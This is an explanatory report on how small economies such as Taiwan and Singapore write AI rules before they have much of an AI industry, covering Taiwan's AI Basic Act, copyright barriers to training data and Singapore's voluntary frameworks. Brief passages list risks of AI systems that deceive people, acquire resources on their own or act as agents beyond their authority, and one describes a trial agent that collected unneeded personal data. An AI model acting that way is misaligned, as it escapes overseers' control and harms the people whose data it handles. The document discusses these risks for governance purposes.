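# Small economies writing AI rules before their industry exists

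## Why a small economy might write AI rules early or wait

Several small economies have adopted laws, policies or official guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). Singapore has issued voluntary guidance since 2019, Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in 2023, and the legislatures of Kazakhstan and Taiwan passed AI statutes in late 2025. All four have a nascent AI sector, meaning that people use AI there but few firms develop models, however strong the economy is in hardware or services. Small countries have little legislative time and few skilled officials, so it is not obvious why their governments would use them to write rules for an industry that barely exists there.

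A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, so it can do many different tasks and other firms can build it into many products. Most frontier developers, the companies that train such models at or near the current limit of capability, have their headquarters in the United States, China and a handful of other countries, according to Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (2024). Nearly every other country is what the paper calls a deployer state, where firms and agencies use or adapt models from abroad.

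Early rules in a deployer state raise two questions with different answers. The first is how the rules affect the country itself: whether its citizens get useful protection, whether firms come or stay away, and whether officials learn anything. The second is how they affect frontier risk, the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. A rule on automated lending may protect borrowers in Kigali without changing how a company in California trains its next model. Taiwan could affect frontier AI without any AI law by using export controls, which require firms to get government permission before sending listed goods or technology to certain buyers or countries.

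### Four economies that fit the description unevenly

The four governments have chosen different instruments. Hard law can be enforced by a court or regulator, while soft law is official guidance that people may ignore without a direct legal penalty. Taiwan's statute is a basic act, which sets principles and instructs government bodies but leaves detailed duties to later rules. Governments can also set up a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test a product under supervision, often with temporary exemptions from some of the usual rules.

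In the table below, Taiwan's population comes from Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's population declines for 32nd consecutive month* (2026) and Singapore's from the government's *Overall Population* (2026). The population figures for Rwanda and Kazakhstan are round numbers. Output is the International Monetary Fund's 2026 estimate at market exchange rates.

| Economy | Population | Output (US$) | Main AI instrument | Date |
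|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 23.2 million | 1,020 billion | Basic act | Passed December 2025 |
| Singapore | 6.2 million | 668 billion | Soft law: voluntary frameworks | First issued January 2019 |
| Rwanda | about 14 million | 19 billion | Soft law: national policy | Approved April 2023 |
| Kazakhstan | about 20 million | 398 billion | Hard law: AI statute | Signed November 2025, in force January 2026 |

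Taiwan is the most awkward case because it already has an AI industry, although it has no frontier developer. Its factories make the chips that frontier AI depends on. Its statistics office expects the economy to grow by 11.05 percent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1987, largely because of world demand for AI, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026). Taiwan is small only in comparison with the largest economies. Its output is higher than Belgium's and about 3 percent of that of the United States.

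Singapore is a rich commercial hub with about eighty times Rwanda's output per head, and it has its own model for Southeast Asian users, though nothing near the frontier. Rwanda comes closest to the description in scale. Agriculture still supplied 20 percent of its output in 2025, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) 2025* (2026). But Rwanda has adopted a policy, which is strictly a plan and not yet a set of rules. Kazakhstan has a binding statute, but its economy is larger than Portugal's, and researchers at Nazarbayev University have built a Kazakh-language model. The four countries differ enough that lessons from one should be applied to the others with care.

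### What a deployer state has to regulate

A country can import AI as it imports other software. A bank can buy a credit-scoring tool, a hospital can subscribe to a transcription service, and a tax office can license a fraud detector without anyone in the country having trained a model. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government. The OECD's members are mostly rich, so the survey is weak evidence about a country like Rwanda. Das and Guha also collected 8,368 records from public registers and inventories, covering 72 countries. These records include only what agencies chose or had to disclose, so actual use is probably wider.

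In the same survey, only three of the countries required their agencies to list the AI systems they use, while another ten kept lists that agencies could choose to contribute to. Even a very small government could keep such a list, and without one it does not know what it would be regulating.

*When the framework doesn't fit* (2026), an opinion article by Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the Cayman Islands' digital strategy, argues that residents there use the same platforms and automated decision systems as people in London or New York, so the islands face nearly the same risks as larger places but have less capacity to respond. The islands have 89,000 people, a small civil service and no dedicated AI regulator.

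Still, a country with something to regulate may not need an AI law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on AI governance, argues that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. It concludes that a complete overhaul is unnecessary, though not that existing law is enough. In the Cayman Islands, this approach has led to a plan to train the financial regulator and the ombudsman to handle AI, which Deasey-Weinstein considers more sensible at that scale than creating a new agency. A government that delays an AI statute can therefore still have rules that apply to AI in the meantime.

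### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard way to think about timing comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, a government can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, steering it has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes Collingridge's observation that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

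Change becomes harder because people come to rely on the technology. Suppose a health ministry has retrained its nurses, redesigned its forms and signed a five-year contract around one company's diagnostic model. A new rule that the model cannot meet would threaten the ministry's budget as well as the company's sales, so both organizations would oppose it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how, by the time officials know which controls they want, constituencies with an interest in keeping the technology stand in the way.

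Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He advised making decisions that can be corrected: keep several technical options open, avoid depending on a few large and specialised systems, look for errors continually, and manage entrenchment before it sets in. For a small government, that advice favours guidance that a ministry can reissue, sandboxes with an end date, and basic acts that leave the detail to regulations. It also favours procurement contracts that let an agency change suppliers, which may help the government keep control later as much as any statute would.

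The dilemma is different for small states that deploy AI but don't build frontier models. They never had much control over how those models are designed, so they lose little on that front by waiting. They can, however, miss the chance to shape how AI is used at home. A country where adoption lags may be lucky, because it can watch effects appear abroad before its own agencies become dependent on AI. That advantage may not last long, since a general-purpose model can reach users in most countries within days of its release.

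Delay may also do more harm than the simple dilemma implies. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that losses from early intervention tend to add up, while losses from delay can multiply because a failure in one connected system spreads to others. The paper is concerned with cases such as AI in critical infrastructure. Its argument supports acting before the evidence is complete where a power grid or payment network already relies on AI. It is much weaker for an economy whose few AI systems do not yet connect to one another.

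### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows what the choice turns on. All the numbers here are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

In a simple example, a government weighs costs and benefits over two years. A rule that fits the technology prevents harm worth 10 a year, and any rule costs 3 a year to run. A rule written now has a 50 percent chance of fitting. If it doesn't fit, it prevents no harm in the first year, and the government then rewrites it at a cost of 8, after which it fits. If the government waits a year, it knows more and the chance of a fit rises to 90 percent, but the rule operates only in the second year.

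An early rule that fits yields 20 in benefits less 6 in running costs, or 14. An early misfit yields 10 in the second year, less 6 in running costs and 8 for the rewriting, or −4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so:

- Writing early: 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (−4) = 5
- Waiting: 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

Waiting is slightly better. The result depends heavily on the cost of rewriting the rule, which the government has to do half the time. If rewriting cost 6, the two choices would tie, and below 6 the early rule would be better. This illustrates Collingridge's advice about correctable decisions.

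Now suppose that the country has hardly any AI to regulate in the first year, so that a fitting rule is worth only 2 in that year and 10 in the next. A rule written early then yields 12 − 6 = 6 if it fits. If it doesn't fit, it yields 10 − 6 = 4, even if rewriting is free. The average is 5, which is less than the 6 from waiting. More generally, writing early is better only if the first-year value of a fitting rule exceeds the cost of rewriting by more than 4. A country with a nascent AI sector tends to fail that test because the first-year value is too low, even if its government can rewrite rules easily.

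In that situation, early rules need another benefit to justify them. If rewriting is free, that benefit must be worth more than 1. If rewriting still costs 8, writing early yields only 1 and the extra benefit must exceed 5. Two benefits are commonly proposed. Clear rules might attract firms that dislike legal uncertainty, and drafting and running a rule might build skills in government that reading would not. Deasey-Weinstein adds that small jurisdictions are fast, since in the Cayman Islands every relevant decision-maker fits into one room and officials can test and revise an approach within months. This implies that rewriting costs little there, but the claim comes from an official with an interest in it and lacks measured results. Even if it is right, low rewriting costs do not supply the missing first-year value.

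Two of the assumptions favour waiting. The first is that a late rule is no harder to introduce than an early one. If entrenchment adds more than 1 to the cost of the late rule in the original case, the early rule comes out ahead. The second is that a year of waiting brings knowledge. Waiting beats the early rule's cost of 5 only if the chance of a fit exceeds 80 percent, which depends on someone else having tried a rule in the meantime. The European Union's AI Act was supposed to be the main test, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside already regulated products. A government waiting for the European results will therefore wait longer than a year.

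The example also values a bad rule at zero, which leaves out any damage the rule does. A badly fitting rule that drives away the country's few start-ups is worse than no rule, and each unit of such damage in the first year lowers the value of writing early by half a unit.

### How rules spread from one government to another

Few small governments draft rules from scratch. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms of policy diffusion, the spread of a policy between governments: learning, competition, coercion (or pressure) and imitation. Of these, only learning makes a rule more likely to suit the country that adopts it.

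Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate learning, competition, imitation and coercion by studying antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. A city learns when it adopts a policy because the policy worked elsewhere. Under competition, a city considers economic side effects, and may hold back from a restaurant smoking ban if it fears that diners will drive to the next town. A city imitates when it copies a larger neighbour to resemble it, without much thought about consequences. Coercion in this study came from state governments, which could pass laws that overrode or limited local ones.

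The mechanisms look somewhat different between countries. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes coercion by powerful states and international lenders, which threaten sanctions or promise aid, and competition among countries, which cut the cost of business to attract investment and sell exports. It also describes how expert communities and international organisations define what a modern state ought to have. For AI, a finance ministry might want lighter rules than a neighbouring country's, or a donor might pay consultants to draft a national strategy.

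The antismoking study found that smaller cities were worse at learning, more exposed to competition and more inclined to imitate. If the same holds for countries, the worked example overstates the benefit of waiting, because a government that waits a year and then copies a prestigious law has not raised its chance of a fit to 90 percent. The inference from American cities to sovereign states is loose, however. Shipan and Volden also could not directly observe whether each city's policy succeeded, so they counted wide adoption elsewhere as an opportunity to learn. They justified this by citing later research showing that antismoking laws work. AI laws have no such record yet, so a ministry that counts how many countries have passed one learns only how popular they are.

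### The Brussels effect and the limits of a small market

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the Union's borders, either because firms apply them worldwide or because other legislatures copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the theory, and Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out its five conditions:

1. The market is large enough that firms want to be in it.
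2. The regulator has the capacity to design and impose its rules.
3. The rules are strict, so that a product that meets them will usually meet the rules elsewhere.
4. Demand is inelastic, which means roughly that buyers cannot leave and stricter rules do not shrink the market much.
5. Firms cannot cheaply split the product into one version for the regulated market and another for everyone else.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two decisions an AI company makes when it faces a new rule. It first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or maintain two versions. The rule spreads to other markets only if the company stays and sells the compliant product everywhere.

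A small market gives a company little reason to comply with strict rules rather than leave. The four economies in the table together produce about $2.1 trillion a year, against $22.8 trillion for the European Union. Much of the cost of compliance is a one-off expense, which a company can spread over many sales in Europe but very few in Rwanda. Most small states also have limited regulatory capacity, though Singapore probably does not. Any legislature can write strict rules, but in a small market they give a company a reason to withhold its product. The other two conditions depend more on the product than on the country. Residents of a small country, like those of a large one, cannot easily move to another market. A model that is hard to re-engineer for Germany is just as hard to re-engineer for Kazakhstan, but the company loses little by leaving Kazakhstan.

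Small economies are far more likely to follow AI rules written elsewhere than to write rules that other countries follow. A standard-taker is a country that adopts rules or technical standards written by others, with little say over their content, and many countries are in that position for AI. A 2024 United Nations report, which Deasey-Weinstein cites, counted 118 countries that took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Some European rules apply without any local decision, because the EU's AI Act covers developers and providers anywhere if people in the EU use their systems' output.

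It is less certain that legislatures will also copy the act. Before it was adopted, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the countries most likely to copy it were those that are smaller than the United States and China, need compatibility with Europe, and have no large AI companies to object. Economies with a nascent AI sector come close to fitting this description. Almada, writing after the act was finished, expects it to have less influence than Europe's data protection law had. Japan and South Korea have put more weight on promoting innovation, and many governments lack the technical and legal staff to apply the act's provisions on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The European Union has also had trouble applying the act. By May 2026, only 8 of its 27 members had named the single point of contact it requires.

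## Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act while the European Union was still working out how to apply its own AI law. Taiwan's law is much lighter, with twenty short articles, nearly all addressed to the government. Taiwan legislated early but put off the rules that companies would have to follow, which is one possible answer to the problem of timing.

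### From the first draft to the final vote

Legislators began proposing AI bills in May 2019, as the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin recounts in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), an article on the act and intellectual property. The National Science and Technology Council (the science council), which oversees research policy, published the government's own draft on 15 July 2024 and took comments until 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Basic law on artificial intelligence*.

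In February 2025 the cabinet moved the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). According to Chang, it did so because the bill touched on national security and high-risk AI, and because MODA already handled risk management and data governance. On 11 June legislators agreed to wait for a cabinet bill, due by 15 July. The Taipei Times reported that two committees met again on 4 August, still without a cabinet bill, and settled only the title and three provisions. The cabinet approved its version on 28 August.

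That version differed only slightly from the 2024 draft. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) explains that the cabinet wanted no new agency and expected MODA to coordinate the other ministries as they wrote detailed rules. However, the cabinet's bill followed the convention for Taiwanese basic acts and did not name a competent authority, the body legally in charge of a statute.

The two opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, had the votes to change this, and on 23 December 2025 they inserted a clause that made the science council the competent authority. Legislators from the governing Democratic Progressive Party objected that basic laws traditionally don't name one, according to the Taipei Times. Neither the newspaper nor Chang explains why the opposition preferred the council to MODA. Two possible reasons are that the council had written the first draft and that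 MODA had missed its deadline, for which opposition legislators had criticised it during the summer. The legislature also required a national AI strategy committee under the premier, although the cabinet thought existing meetings between ministries could do the same work.

The title matters less than the dispute over it suggests. The council provides the committee's staff, and ministries must consult it when they interpret the act on matters existing law doesn't cover. The cabinet's bill would have had them consult the "central digital authority" instead (TIPLO, *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island*, 2025). MODA kept the job of writing a risk classification framework and a say in which products count as high-risk, and each ministry kept control of its own field. The act took effect on 14 January 2026, the day the president promulgated it.

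### What the articles require, and of whom

The table below follows the official text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026), from Taiwan's Presidential Office.

| Subject | Article | Content | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | 3 | A system that can operate autonomously and uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | No one |
| Seven principles | 4 | Values to follow in promoting AI | Government |
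| Warnings | 5 | Clear precautions or warnings on high-risk products | Ministries, then firms if a ministry requires it |
| Budgets and incentives | 9, 10 | Funding within fiscal capacity, subsidies, tax breaks and a yearly report on results | Government |
| Experimental environments | 11 | Settings in which to try out innovative products and services | No one (ministries may create them) |
| Data sharing | 13 | Open data, sharing and reuse, and better training data | Government |
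| Labour protection | 15 | Training to close skills gaps, and job counselling for people who lose work to AI | Government |
| Liability and insurance | 17 | Rules on who is responsible for high-risk uses, with remedies, compensation or insurance | Government |
| Revision of other laws | 18 | New or amended rules within two years | Government |
| Official use of AI | 19 | Risk assessments and internal controls | Government agencies |

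The Act's definition of AI is close to those used elsewhere, but it mentions machine learning as well as algorithms. Read literally, it excludes a program that applies hand-written rules, such as a simple benefits calculator, even if its mistakes are equally harmful.

Article 4 makes the government responsible for following seven principles when it promotes AI: sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. The transparency principle calls for appropriate disclosure or labelling of AI output, but a company that leaves its output unlabelled does not breach the article, because the duty falls on the government.

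Several of the other duties bind even the government only loosely. The budget article sets no amount. The labour article provides for counselling suited to a person's ability to work, but sets no level of benefit and places no obligation on the employer who replaced that person with software. Ministries may choose to create experimental environments for AI, and Taiwan already had separate sandbox statutes for financial technology and unmanned vehicles.

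The liability article's requirements do not cover research and development before a product is put to use, but they do cover tests in real settings and products or services offered to others. A university laboratory could train a diagnostic model without falling under the future liability rules, but the rules would apply once it tried the model on patients in a clinic.

### The position of a private firm

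Suppose a company in Taichung sells software that looks for lung cancer in hospital scans. When the act came into force, the company did not have to register, file an assessment or change its product. The act also contains no fines.

Three of the articles could create duties for the company later, but only after an official body acts. Under Article 5, the health ministry could consult MODA, classify the software as high-risk and require a warning. Article 16 requires ministries to restrict or prohibit harmful applications, but they must use other laws to do so, such as the medical devices law. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses.

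Until then, a patient harmed by the software would have to rely on older law. In *AI Watch*, a legal guide published by White & Case, Li and Hsiung point to the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Act. They conclude, as does Chang, that the AI act places no obligations on the private sector. Some other Taiwanese laws do bind private persons directly. Amendments to the Criminal Code in 2023 raised the penalties for fraud with computer-generated images or voices and made sexual deepfakes a crime, according to Morrison Foerster.

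The act places no direct, enforceable duty on private firms today, but it could still help or harm a company indirectly, through the interpretation of existing law. Until ministries revise their rules, Article 18 lets them fill gaps in existing law by interpreting it in line with the act. Under Article 11, where rules conflict, the interpretation that promotes new technology should generally take priority.

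### The risk classification framework

The main product of the act so far is MODA's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), the AI risk classification framework that the ministry issued on 7 July 2026. It sorts risks into three classes with 20 subcategories:

- **Flaws in the design of the AI system (8):** security holes, lack of transparency, behaviour that departs from human intentions, dangerous capabilities, privacy violations, infringement of intellectual property, discrimination, and false or misleading output.
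- **Problems in operation and human use (6):** over-reliance, loss of human autonomy, illegal content, fraud and deepfakes, cyberattacks, and AI agents that exceed their authority.
- **Effects on society and the environment (6):** unsafe competition between companies or countries, concentration of power, worse jobs and inequality, damage to creative work, environmental harm, and information manipulation.

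Ministries apply the framework in four steps. For banks' credit-scoring tools, for example, the financial regulator first records what the tools do, which technology they use and whom they affect. Second, it checks them against all 20 subcategories, and would probably mark at least discrimination and lack of transparency. Third, it assesses whether any of those risks could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. If so, credit scoring is a high-risk application. Finally, the regulator compares the risks with its existing rules and decides what to add.

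In the third step, the regulator has to judge the risk as if no existing law or technical safeguard reduced it, and need not show that anyone has been harmed. The framework's examples of serious harm include refusing credit with no explanation or appeal, and excluding a group from basic financial services. A bank's tool could therefore be classed as high-risk even if the bank is well supervised. This approach makes sense for identifying risks before weighing remedies, but it could also put a large share of ordinary business software in the high-risk class, where it would be subject to warnings and liability rules.

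The regulator has wide discretion in the fourth step. It may encourage an industry code, offer guidance, demand disclosure, require prior approval or ban a use whose risk no available technique can control. It must also consider what society loses by not adopting AI. If it cannot tell whether an application is dangerous, it should monitor it and reassess it at the next review.

The list includes several frontier risks. Under dangerous capabilities, for example, it describes systems that can deceive people or acquire resources on their own, and it cites helping someone obtain controlled dangerous substances as an example of serious harm. However, ministries assess uses of AI within the industries they supervise, and a general-purpose model trained in California is neither a use nor part of any one Taiwanese industry. A ministry could limit how a Taiwanese hospital or power company uses the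 model, but the framework provides no way to influence its training. The framework also excludes military AI.

For now, the framework is an instruction to officials. Tseng and Cheng write in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that it "does not directly bind AI applications by non-government entities." It will affect companies through the rules that ministries base on it.

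### Progress on the follow-up rules

The act's institutions are in place, but most of its rules are not. At its first meeting, on 23 June 2026, the national AI strategy committee adopted a plan for "sovereign AI" based on local data and democratic values, with education, medicine, finance and justice as demonstration areas, according to *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

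MODA sent a draft of the framework to the cabinet in March 2026 and hoped for approval by the end of May, according to the minutes of a meeting that month, *第24次主管會議紀錄* (2026). It issued the framework about five weeks after that target.

When the legislature passed the act, it adopted a resolution giving MODA and other agencies three months, until March 2026, to assess the effects of AI on human rights, children and gender equality. The three reports were public by mid-July, and deepfakes were among the top three risks in each, according to CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026). The assessments give ministries a starting point, but experts' rankings of risks do not show how often the harms occur.

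The rules that matter most to companies will come from each ministry, and will set out which applications are high-risk, what warnings they need and who pays when they fail. *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* (Tseng, July 2026) still described binding rules for developers and deployers as a future step. The act gives ministries until 14 January 2028 to revise their rules, so they are not legally late, and it sets no penalty for missing that date.

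### Model building and the shortage of text

Taiwan's model builders have more pressing problems than the act. In a speech reported in Wang's *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略* (2026), Chan Fang-kuan, deputy head of the government's planning agency, said that the AI industry still focused heavily on hardware and needed to improve considerably in talent, model development and business. The government is backing a language model for finance with 16 financial institutions, and plans to raise public computing capacity from 124 to 449 petaflops (a measure of computing speed) by 2028.

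More computing power will not help much without suitable text. The developer Wu Che-yu estimates that traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan, make up less than 1 percent of the Chinese text on which the leading models train. Wu and others worry that these models therefore absorb vocabulary and political assumptions from China. BusinessNext's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026) describes the public collection of Taiwanese texts for training AI that MODA set up in response in late 2025. By October 2026 this corpus held 7,161 items, of which only 111, about 1.6 percent, came from private sources. Items vary in length, so the private share of the text may differ. But publishers, magazines and news organisations own much of the best writing and have contributed very little.

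In September 2026 Taiwan's minister of digital affairs invited publishers and e-book platforms to license their work voluntarily. Few responded, partly because the ministry asked for the work without payment. The Open Culture Foundation, which supports open-source projects, had more success with a small project to train a model. It offered media and teaching companies a one-off fee, limited the use of their data to two years and promised them early access to the finished model.

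Copyright law is the other obstacle. Training a model on text requires copying it, and Chambers' *Generative AI Under Taiwan Law* explains that scraping and storing text for this purpose counts as reproduction under the Copyright Act. Taiwan's intellectual property office took the same view in 2023 and said developers needed permission. Developers can argue that their copying is fair use, but courts decide that case by case, and a developer who loses may face criminal as well as civil liability.

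The case developers mention most began in July 2025. A doctoral student at National Taiwan University had collected text in traditional characters from an American open-source site and shared it for free. The collection included 140,000 CNA news items, and the agency filed a criminal complaint. The two sides settled, and the student apologised and took down the whole collection. Wu, whose project gathers articles about Taiwan for AI models, told Business Today that his team now discards any text if there is the slightest doubt about its copyright. He also said that the threat of prosecution leaves developers with almost no bargaining power in civil settlements.

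The worry grew in June 2025, when a court found criminal liability in a case where a company had used web crawling to develop a database service, according to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*. Neither case settles whether training a model is lawful. The student's case involved sharing the texts with others and ended without a judgment, and the ruling concerned a different kind of product. Still, a small developer may reasonably decide not to risk being the first test case.

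### Why the act does not settle the copyright problem

Some legislators tried to address this in the act. Article 11, which was not in the cabinet's bill, directs the government to provide "reasonable use" for the development, training and testing of AI. The Copyright Act uses the same Chinese term for fair use. Chang argues that the clause cannot work as an exemption, because only the legislature can write an exception into copyright law and only a court can find fair use in a particular case. Article 11 addresses the government, which can do neither. The article's preference for new technology also cannot override the Copyright Act, since Taiwanese law gives priority to the more specific statute.

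The act's other provisions leave unclear whether a developer can legally copy a newspaper archive to train a model. Legislators dropped a proposal to make the protection of intellectual property a guiding principle, but Article 13 requires the government to ensure that training and its results safeguard intellectual property.

Developers and lawyers who spoke to Business Today want an explicit exemption like those the European Union, Japan and Singapore have for data mining. One lawyer, Chen Chi-tung, proposes removing criminal liability for training while requiring developers to disclose their sources. The chair of the Open Culture Foundation suggests official guidance listing acceptable uses, which would be faster. Chang opposes an exemption because he thinks developers should pay for valuable text, as database companies did before them, and he wants the government to set an example by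 buying licences. The Open Culture Foundation's deals suggest that paying can work, at least on a small scale, but they do not show that a developer could negotiate with thousands of owners, which is why Chen also favours collective licences like those for music.

In October 2026 the intellectual property office was still studying whether to change the law, and MODA referred questions about copyright to that office.

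### The value and cost of leaving out the details

The best argument for a principles-only act is that the government can easily correct it. MODA can revise its framework without returning to the legislature, and has promised to review the list of risks regularly. No company has yet built a compliance department around the act, so a change of direction would waste little private money. Legislators elsewhere have already amended or proposed amending more detailed laws. The EU's AI Act was amended in 2026, two years after its publication, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In South Korea, whose AI law took effect in the same month as Taiwan's, legislators introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to An's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026).

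The Korean figure is weak evidence, since legislators often introduce bills that never pass, and some of the Korean bills would add duties while others would relax them. The argument also applies only partly to Taiwan, because the statute itself took 17 months to get from published draft to final vote, and amending it could be slow too. Only the guidance issued under it is easy to change. Once ministries turn that guidance into binding rules, companies will spend money to comply and revision will become more expensive.

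For companies, the act is closer to a decision to wait than to an early rule. In its first two years it prevents little harm but also places little burden on companies, and ministries must use the time to review AI in their fields. That preparation could be the extra benefit that early legislation needs where the industry is small. Whether it is depends on how seriously ministries carry out the review, and they have had the framework only since July.

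Critics say the same gaps create uncertainty. A company cannot know whether its product will be classed as high-risk until the relevant ministry decides, and two ministries could judge similar software differently. An insurer asked to cover a diagnostic tool does not know what liability rule will apply in 2028. Digitimes warned in August 2025 that Taiwan should avoid vague provisions like those in South Korea's law, which left unclear whether the "user" of a medical AI system was the hospital, the physician or someone else. Vague terms do less harm in Taiwan for now because no company's duties depend on them, but they will do more if ministries copy them into binding rules.

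The act also gives citizens little they can use. Chang considers its greatest defect the failure to spell out people's basic rights in the development and use of AI, rather than the lack of penalties. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, for example, gains no new claim against the employer. MODA's *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, the human rights assessment, answers part of this criticism by noting that the constitution, the data protection law and the Employment Service Act still apply when a decision involves AI. The applicant may therefore have a remedy under those laws, but it would exist without the AI act.

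The evidence so far better supports the criticism that the act lacks protections than the criticism that it creates harmful uncertainty. The uncertainty developers report is about copyright and predates the act. Article 18 gives the government a deadline for addressing it, because ministries must bring laws that conflict with the act into line by January 2028. But the intellectual property office would first have to decide whether the Copyright Act conflicts with the AI act, which calls for both reasonable use and the protection of intellectual property.

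## Singapore's voluntary AI guidance

Singapore has no equivalent of Taiwan's AI act, which binds the government but places almost no obligations on companies. Singapore's officials instead write voluntary guidance for companies, and the latest has about fifty pages on how to deploy AI agents. Parliament has passed binding rules only for a few specific harms, such as faked videos of election candidates.

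### From principles to a testing toolkit

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms in 2018, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. The government published its Model AI Governance Framework, for all industries, in January 2019 and revised it a year later, according to Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026).

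The revised framework covers who in a company is responsible for its AI, how involved a person is in each decision, how the company manages its data and models, and what it tells customers. A company decides how involved a person should be by estimating how likely harm is and how severe it would be. An online shop can let software recommend shoes unsupervised, while a hospital should have a doctor make the final diagnosis. The bank DBS assesses its models with a matrix of probability and severity, according to a parliamentary reply from MCI, the ministry then in charge of digital policy.

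In 2022, Singapore's government announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Companies can use this testing framework and software toolkit to check their claims about fairness. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's AI verification framework welcomed by industry* described it as a minimum viable product, or basic first version, for developers and owners who want to be more open about how their systems perform. A bank could run the software on its credit-scoring model to see whether errors fall more heavily on one group of applicants, and complete a checklist on how staff oversee the model. The toolkit sets no pass mark, and the bank decides whether to share the results.

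MCI told parliament that people broadly agreed AI should be explainable, transparent, fair and human-centric, but that technical standards were still at an early stage. To set a binding limit on unfairness, officials would have had to choose a number before specialists had agreed on what to measure.

In 2023 the government set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the toolkit with companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The foundation later added Project Moonshot, a toolkit for evaluating language models. The foundation and the government now run a testing sandbox that pairs companies with specialist testers. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) dates the sandbox to July 2025.

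The framework for generative AI followed in May 2024. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *GenAI & Agentic AI Frameworks*, more than 50 organisations contributed to the framework, and its nine themes include training data, incident reporting, labels showing where content came from, and safety research. Several of the themes concern the companies that train models, nearly all of which are outside Singapore.

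### What the framework for AI agents asks of a company

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans a series of steps and takes actions such as editing a database or making a payment. On 22 January 2026 Singapore launched guidance for companies that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), formerly MCI, announced it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the guidance as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version.

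Singapore revised its guidance in four months, far less time than Taiwan took to pass its AI act. Revising the guidance is easy partly because it doesn't change any company's legal duties.

IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). An agent that can only read files is fairly safe even if it chooses its own steps. One that can browse the web, write code and release it to customers needs closer control. The guidance has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions.

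The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront. A company considers how much damage an error could do, which depends on whether the agent handles sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It also considers how likely an error is, because agents are less predictable when they have complex tasks or more autonomy. It then gives the agent only the tools and data the task requires. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

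The second dimension is making humans meaningfully accountable. A company does this by dividing responsibility among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and by setting its suppliers' obligations in contracts. People should approve actions that are high-stakes or irreversible, such as payments and permanent deletions. But reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that usually works, and one who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them. IMDA therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how long they take.

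The third dimension covers technical controls, where IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in a prompt. A company that does not want an agent to delete files should withhold the delete tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. IMDA also advises companies to test the whole sequence of actions repeatedly, because the same request can produce different results. In one trial that Google ran with Singapore agencies, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included personal details that the application did not need in a significant number of cases.

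Even a well-tested agent should reach users gradually. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems, and blocked connections to external tool servers. It is now extending access to other agencies.

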